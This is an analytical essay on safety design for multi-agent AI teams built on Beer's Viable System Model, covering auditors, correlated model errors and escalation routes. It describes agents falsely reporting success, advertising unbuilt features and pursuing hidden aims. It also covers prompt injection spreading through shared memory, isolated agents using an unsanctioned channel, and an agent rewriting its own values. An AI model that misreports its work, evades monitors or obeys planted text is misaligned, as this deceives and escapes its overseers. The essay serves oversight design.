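Another version of the team should keep an "auditor" agent that costs the same to run but sees only the other agents' reports. If it catches as many false reports as the real auditor, the benefit comes from having a second model read the text, and direct inspection adds nothing. Researchers would also have to search the logs for agents that take over a missing function, because a coding agent that starts checking another agent's files restores part of System 3*, even if the configuration leaves it out.

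The main difficulty is the number of runs needed, because language models behave differently from one run to the next. If the full team fails in 20% of runs and the team without an auditor fails in 30%, researchers need about 290 runs of each version, or roughly 2,000 for all seven, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If removing the auditor doubled the failure rate to 40%, about 80 runs of each would be enough. With ten runs of each, researchers would usually miss even a doubling.

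Ordinary code should do the scoring wherever possible, and any people who score should not know which version they are judging. The runs also have to be long, because Beer's claim is about survival and a team that finishes its work in an hour may never need to adapt. A simulation could compress a month of orders, price changes and breakdowns into a day. Kant's proposal for Factorio, in which a second agent cuts the power or changes the goal, would provide such an environment.

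Removing functions can show whether a team needs each of them, but not whether a quite different structure would work equally well. Testing that requires comparing the team with an alternative, such as one lead agent with a group of helpers, given the same budget and faced with the same events.

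## What happens when a component cannot be trusted?

The go-to-market agent that advertised two unbuilt features at Enderle's firm could have done so for at least four reasons. It could have misread a planning document. It could have reported that Product Development had confirmed the features when it had never asked. It could have followed an instruction planted in a competitor's web page. Or it could have been pursuing an aim of its own, such as attracting as many visitors as possible, whether or not the page was accurate.

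The false advertisement looks the same whether it comes from a misread planning document or from planted text, but the two causes need different remedies. A clearer document would prevent only the misreading.

| Case | Who addresses it | Means |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a mistake | ViableOS, *The Incomplete Agent*, Kellogg, Telukunta and colleagues | Audit by another company's model, comparison with real data, a second model that reads messages, checks that feed back into planning |
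| An agent reports success falsely | ViableOS | Audit of the work itself, evidence for each completed order |
| Hostile input steers an agent | Telukunta and colleagues, and ViableOS in part | Narrow access to tools, rules for shared memory, simulated attacks |
| An agent pursues its own aim | Nobody in full, tkellogg in outline | Outside checks at unpredictable times |

Most of the designers focus on the first two cases, and Enderle treats the second as a form of the first. In a reply to signalstack, Enderle writes that an agent that overstates its success isn't lying but counts the final state as a success and has no incentive to mention the problems along the way.

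Most of the designers give too little attention to planted text. In the incidents that Telukunta and colleagues recorded, one of the most common mechanisms was planted instructions that made a single agent leak data or transfer money.

### Does a second model catch the first one's mistakes?

ViableOS runs its auditor on a model from a different company, "to prevent correlated hallucinations", and gives it read-only access to the other agents' work. Read-only access limits the harm a faulty auditor can do. It also stops the auditor from fixing faults without telling anyone.

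The second rule helps only if models from different companies make different mistakes, and often they don't. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than comparable models from different companies. In a second set of 349 models, the difference was about seven points, and a shared base architecture added another eight.

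More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure, and finds that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. A firm that replaces a weak auditor with a strong one may therefore gain accuracy but lose some independence.

Adding more auditors helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent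 judges that k correlated ones are worth:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be only as useful as about 2.6 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

Two other measurements need more caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But surprising events lead all forecasters to make errors, so some of that correlation comes from the events rather than the models. Ali's *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) shows that multiple-choice tests can also mislead. Across 24 models, the largest pattern in the errors beyond overall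 skill came from a preference for certain answer letters, and this pattern depended on one small model.

A worked example shows what correlation does to an audit. Suppose the auditor has to decide whether each feature on a website exists. These are yes-or-no questions, so if both models are wrong they give the same answer, and the auditor misses the error. Suppose also that each model alone would get a share e of the questions wrong. When the working agent is wrong, the chance that the auditor is wrong too is

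e + φ(1 − e)

Without correlation, this is simply e. With Kohli's correlation and an e of 20%, it is 51%.

| Per 1,000 questions | Each model wrong on 20% | Each model wrong on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Working agent's errors | 200 | 50 |
| Errors that an independent auditor misses | 40 | 2.5 |
| Errors that a correlated auditor misses | 103 | 21 |

Better models leave fewer errors overall, but correlation then increases the number of missed errors by a larger factor. The correlated auditor misses about two and a half times as many errors as the independent one in the first column, and more than eight times as many in the second. It also wrongly rejects fewer good items (97 instead of 160 in the first column), so an operator who prefers the auditor that rejects the least work would choose the worse one.

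These figures describe an auditor that answers from what its model already contains. The ViableOS auditor is supposed to open the files, and evidence of that kind seems to matter more than which company developed the model. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) gave three small models from different developers statements made false by changing a number. Of 214 such statements that a stronger model could detect, there were about 34 that all three models accepted. If the models had had the same error rates but independent errors, there would have been about 11. When the models also received a trusted reference text, they never all accepted the same false statement.

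Larger models did no better without references. Three larger models unanimously accepted 21 of 190 false scientific claims, while three small models unanimously accepted 10.

However, the references have to be good. When Zhou and Lin used the results of a crude keyword search as references, the small models rejected nearly all the false scientific claims, but they accepted only about 30% of the true ones, compared with about 60% without references. References can also make the models miss other faults. Of 300 statements that contradicted themselves, the models accepted 42 with references and about four without. Similarly, an auditor that compares a web page with a list of shipped features could pass a page that gives two different prices.

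Some checks don't need a language model. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *stop asking large language models to verify large language*, gives examples with definite answers, such as whether a quoted passage appears in the cited document. Ordinary software can answer such questions, and it gives the same answer every time. Its rules may be incomplete, but it doesn't share the working agent's errors. Signalstack's check that a file really changed works this way.

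An auditor can find errors only in the work it examines. Enderle's February configuration has the auditor read the last five code changes every two weeks. If bad changes occur at random and make up one in twenty, a set of five will include at least one 23% of the time. An auditor that misses half of the errors would find one in about 12% of its audits.

### Who hears about a failed audit?

Enderle's quality route, published in March, sends a failed check to System 3 before a human, on the view that System 3 has the context to judge how serious the failure is. This brings ViableOS closer to Beer's original model, in which the audit gives System 3 details that the units' own reports filter out or delay.

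But System 3 also manages the work under audit. Suppose the bread crew's loaves are too light because the bakery's manager cut the crew's hours. The same manager then weighs the loaves and decides whether light loaves matter. A language model has no career to protect, but it can repeat its own error. If System 3 judged it harmless to move an agent to a cheaper model, and the move caused a fault, the same reasoning may lead it to judge the fault harmless too.

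The auditor's independence can also be lost at this step. ViableOS requires the auditor to use another company's model, but System 3 may run on the same model as the agents being audited. Since model judges tend to favour models like themselves, System 3 might favour the audited agent's account over the auditor's. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Enderle's grades of severity also leave a gap, because no human hears about a problem that a retry fixes. If an agent falsely reported ten times in a week that it had saved a file, it would cause ten retries, and the founder might never learn how unreliable it was. Ordinary code could count the retries and report any agent that exceeds a limit. It could also pick out findings that involve customer data, spending or the live product before System 3 judges them. For the rest, the founder could read a random sample of those System 3 had dismissed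 as minor. This would test System 3's judgement without bringing back all the interruptions.

### Who raises the alarm?

In ViableOS, any agent can send an alarm to System 5 and the human. This works when a sound agent notices a problem, but a faulty agent is unlikely to raise the alarm in any of the four cases. If it has misread a document or counted a failed delivery as a success, it hasn't detected an error to report. If it is following planted text, it treats that text as part of its job. If it has an aim of its own, an alarm would interfere with that aim.

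One agent might notice another's mistake, as the shop assistant notices a bad cake from the pastry crew. But ViableOS gives each agent its own workspace and separate sessions to stop agents from interfering with one another, which also gives them fewer chances to see one another's mistakes.

The alternative is a detector outside the agent. tkellogg's notes on Strix list measures of how repetitive the agent's output has become, in addition to the warning about unsaved changes. The notes leave slower analysis of what went wrong to System 3*. Such a detector doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, but somebody has to decide beforehand what it should measure, and neither the repetition measures nor the unsaved-changes warning would catch a well-written false advertisement.

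Detectors, permissions and escalation routes also rely on agents using their assigned channels. In August 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated over an unsanctioned channel in July. ViableOS's permission table governs only messages that pass through the software applying it.

### Hostile input and shared memory

Telukunta and colleagues discuss hostile input more fully than the other proposals do. They assume that a company already has ordinary security, such as authentication and software updates, and treat hostile input as a strain on all four layers of CASE. In their example, a purchasing agent reads a document containing planted instructions. The effects can spread to other agents through shared memory, and then reach the human supervisor as a misleading summary.

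They propose a control for each stage. A gateway outside the language model checks every tool call against the agent's permissions, so planted text may change what the agent attempts but not what it is permitted to do. Only approved agents may write to shared memory, where each entry is labelled with its source and expires after a set time. The label helps staff find and remove whatever a compromised agent wrote, though it does not show whether an entry is true. Before release, the company runs the whole group of agents in a simulation with hostile agents and false memory entries.

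CASE also sets a target for how far a failure may spread. The average number of further failures that one failure causes, k, should stay below 1 even under the heaviest load. If k is constant, one failure leads on average to 1 ÷ (1 − k) failures in total, including itself, which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9.

Restricting access to the memory lowers k. If ten agents read a false entry and each has a 20% chance of acting on it, k is 2 and the failure can keep spreading. If only four can read it, k falls to 0.8, which gives an average total of 5 failures.

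An average can hide the danger of a shared model, though. Suppose each of the ten readers has a 5% chance of acting on the entry, so k is 0.5 whether or not their errors are independent. The chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion if their errors are independent, but 5% if they run on one model and always err together.

For critical work, Telukunta and colleagues ask for different base models or "verified independent failure modes". Verification is the stronger requirement, because models with different names may still fail together. Telukunta and colleagues had a similar problem in their own research, where they used two differently worded prompts to one model as two coders, and they acknowledge that these coders are correlated.

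Zhou and Lin suggest checking whether models are independent by giving them statements known to be false and measuring how often they miss the same ones. Their three models passed this test on statements that contradicted themselves, but when the false statements contained altered numbers instead, a majority of the models accepted about 43% of them. A company would therefore have to repeat the test whenever the agents' work changed.

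The designs built more directly on Beer's five systems do less to address this problem. ViableOS limits agents' tools and messages, which reduces the damage a misdirected agent can do. However, its System 4 agent reads outside material and briefs System 3, so text planted in that material could influence the team's plans without reaching any working agent directly.

### When the fault is in the metasystem

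In Beer's model, System 3 audits the operations below it. None of the three checks in Enderle's configuration tests whether System 3 gave sensible orders or System 4 understood the market.

| Faulty part of ViableOS | Possible result | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | It passes a wrong answer from one unit to another | An audit of the finished work |
| System 3 | It gives a bad order, and the unit proves that it obeyed | A human who reads the weekly report |
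| System 3* | It approves bad work | No assigned check |
| System 4 | It briefs System 3 on a false report | The monthly check of assumptions, in regulated firms |
| System 5 | It gives the human a misleading summary before a decision | The human, by reading the material behind it |

The Vollzug protocol, which tracks whether an agent has carried out an order, makes the problem slightly worse when System 3 cannot be trusted. It pushes units to obey and to supply evidence, but it does not test the order itself, so units that obey more reliably also carry out a mistaken order more completely.

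In a single agent, the same language model may both do the work and define what counts as good work. Strix can edit its own values and decides which events to record as wins. Kellogg recommends judging an agent by comparing its logs with its stated values, which works as long as the values don't change. If Strix gradually neglects research and rewrites its values to favour conversation, its logs will match its values again. The Git history partly solves this problem if Kellogg uses it to compare today's values with those of a month ago.

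The win log could also reinforce poor judgement. Suppose Strix counts every reply on Bluesky as a win, including replies from people correcting its errors. The log would fill with these replies, and the agent's prompt would present the week as a success. The dissonance check, in which a second model reviews Strix's messages, might produce a warning, but Strix makes the final decision on any warning.

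Some people had proposed adding a sixth system to observe the other five. A page on Strix's website, which is a later version of tkellogg's notes, uses recursion to argue that observation belongs to the larger system that contains the agent. For Strix, that larger system is presumably the agent together with Kellogg, so noticing a drift in values is Kellogg's task.

The answer is sound but incomplete, because it depends on someone in the larger system having the time and skill to check the agent, and seeing more than the agent's own account. If Kellogg asked Strix each week whether its values had changed but never opened the history, there would still be a larger system, but no one in it would be observing Strix independently.

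Companies face the same difficulty with the tools that help people supervise. CASE's inequality for adequate oversight multiplies a supervisor's variety by the gain from such tools, and several of the tools Telukunta and colleagues list are AI, including automatic triage and summaries. Suppose 10,000 decisions include 100 errors, and a triage tool forwards 200 cases to the supervisor. An independent tool might forward 80 of the errors, while one that shares the agents' blind spots might forward 49. Because the supervisor reads 200 cases either way, a company that measured gain by the reduction in workload would rate the two tools equally.

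CASE includes a control for faulty oversight, in which companies measure how quickly alerts reach people, the results of emergency drills and the quality of decisions at approval points. The last measure comes closest to testing judgement. A direct test would be to plant known faults among the agents' ordinary work and count how many reach a person. ViableOS could use the same test on its auditor, whose performance nobody currently checks.

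### Do the parts have to share a purpose?

One objection to using Beer's model for AI safety is that it assumes the parts of an organisation share the purpose of the whole. *the viable system model and multi scale agency* suggests defining System 1 units as systems that "share teleology", meaning that they have similar goals. *Pathways to AGI* describes Beer as holding that parts whose autonomy escapes the overall structure no longer belong to the same system. Under these definitions, an agent with a conflicting aim is outside the organisation rather than a faulty part of it, and the model offers little guidance on controlling it.

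Defenders can reply that Beer included System 3* because managers should not take reports on trust. He expected units to present their work selectively and wanted inspections to be sporadic. His idea of pathological autopoiesis also covers a part that serves itself at the expense of the whole, such as the pastry crew with its prestigious wedding cakes. So the model does allow for conflict between a part and the organisation.

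Auditing works well against false reports. An auditor that checks a crew's output directly can catch exaggeration, whether the crew miscounted or lied. Auditing can also catch some effects of hostile input, because an agent that has followed planted text may leave work that doesn't match its original instructions.

An audit is weaker against an agent with a different aim. It compares a claim with the work, and such an agent may do its assigned work well and report it accurately. Suppose the bakery's flour buyer always pays a fair price and keeps honest accounts, but chooses suppliers who might later offer the buyer a job. Each purchase would pass inspection, and only someone who compared many of them would notice the pattern.

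tkellogg's notes go further than the other VSM proposals here. They call for safety checks that observe behaviour directly, don't rely on the agent's account of itself and run at unpredictable times, so that the agent can't adapt to a schedule. They also apply Beer's dictum about purpose, so that a consistent pattern of harmful output counts for more than any stated value. But the dictum needs a pattern to work on. It says little about an agent whose aim has not yet affected its work, or one whose first harmful act can't be undone.

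In those cases, the most useful protections work without anyone knowing the agent's goals. A spending cap enforced by ordinary software limits careless and hostile agents alike, as does withholding the password to the live website. Beer's System 3 gives a reason to ration money and equipment, but he designed it to share them among units that need them for a common task. What an agent must never be able to access, even after a year of excellent work, is a separate question, and a designer who only filled in the five functions could overlook it.
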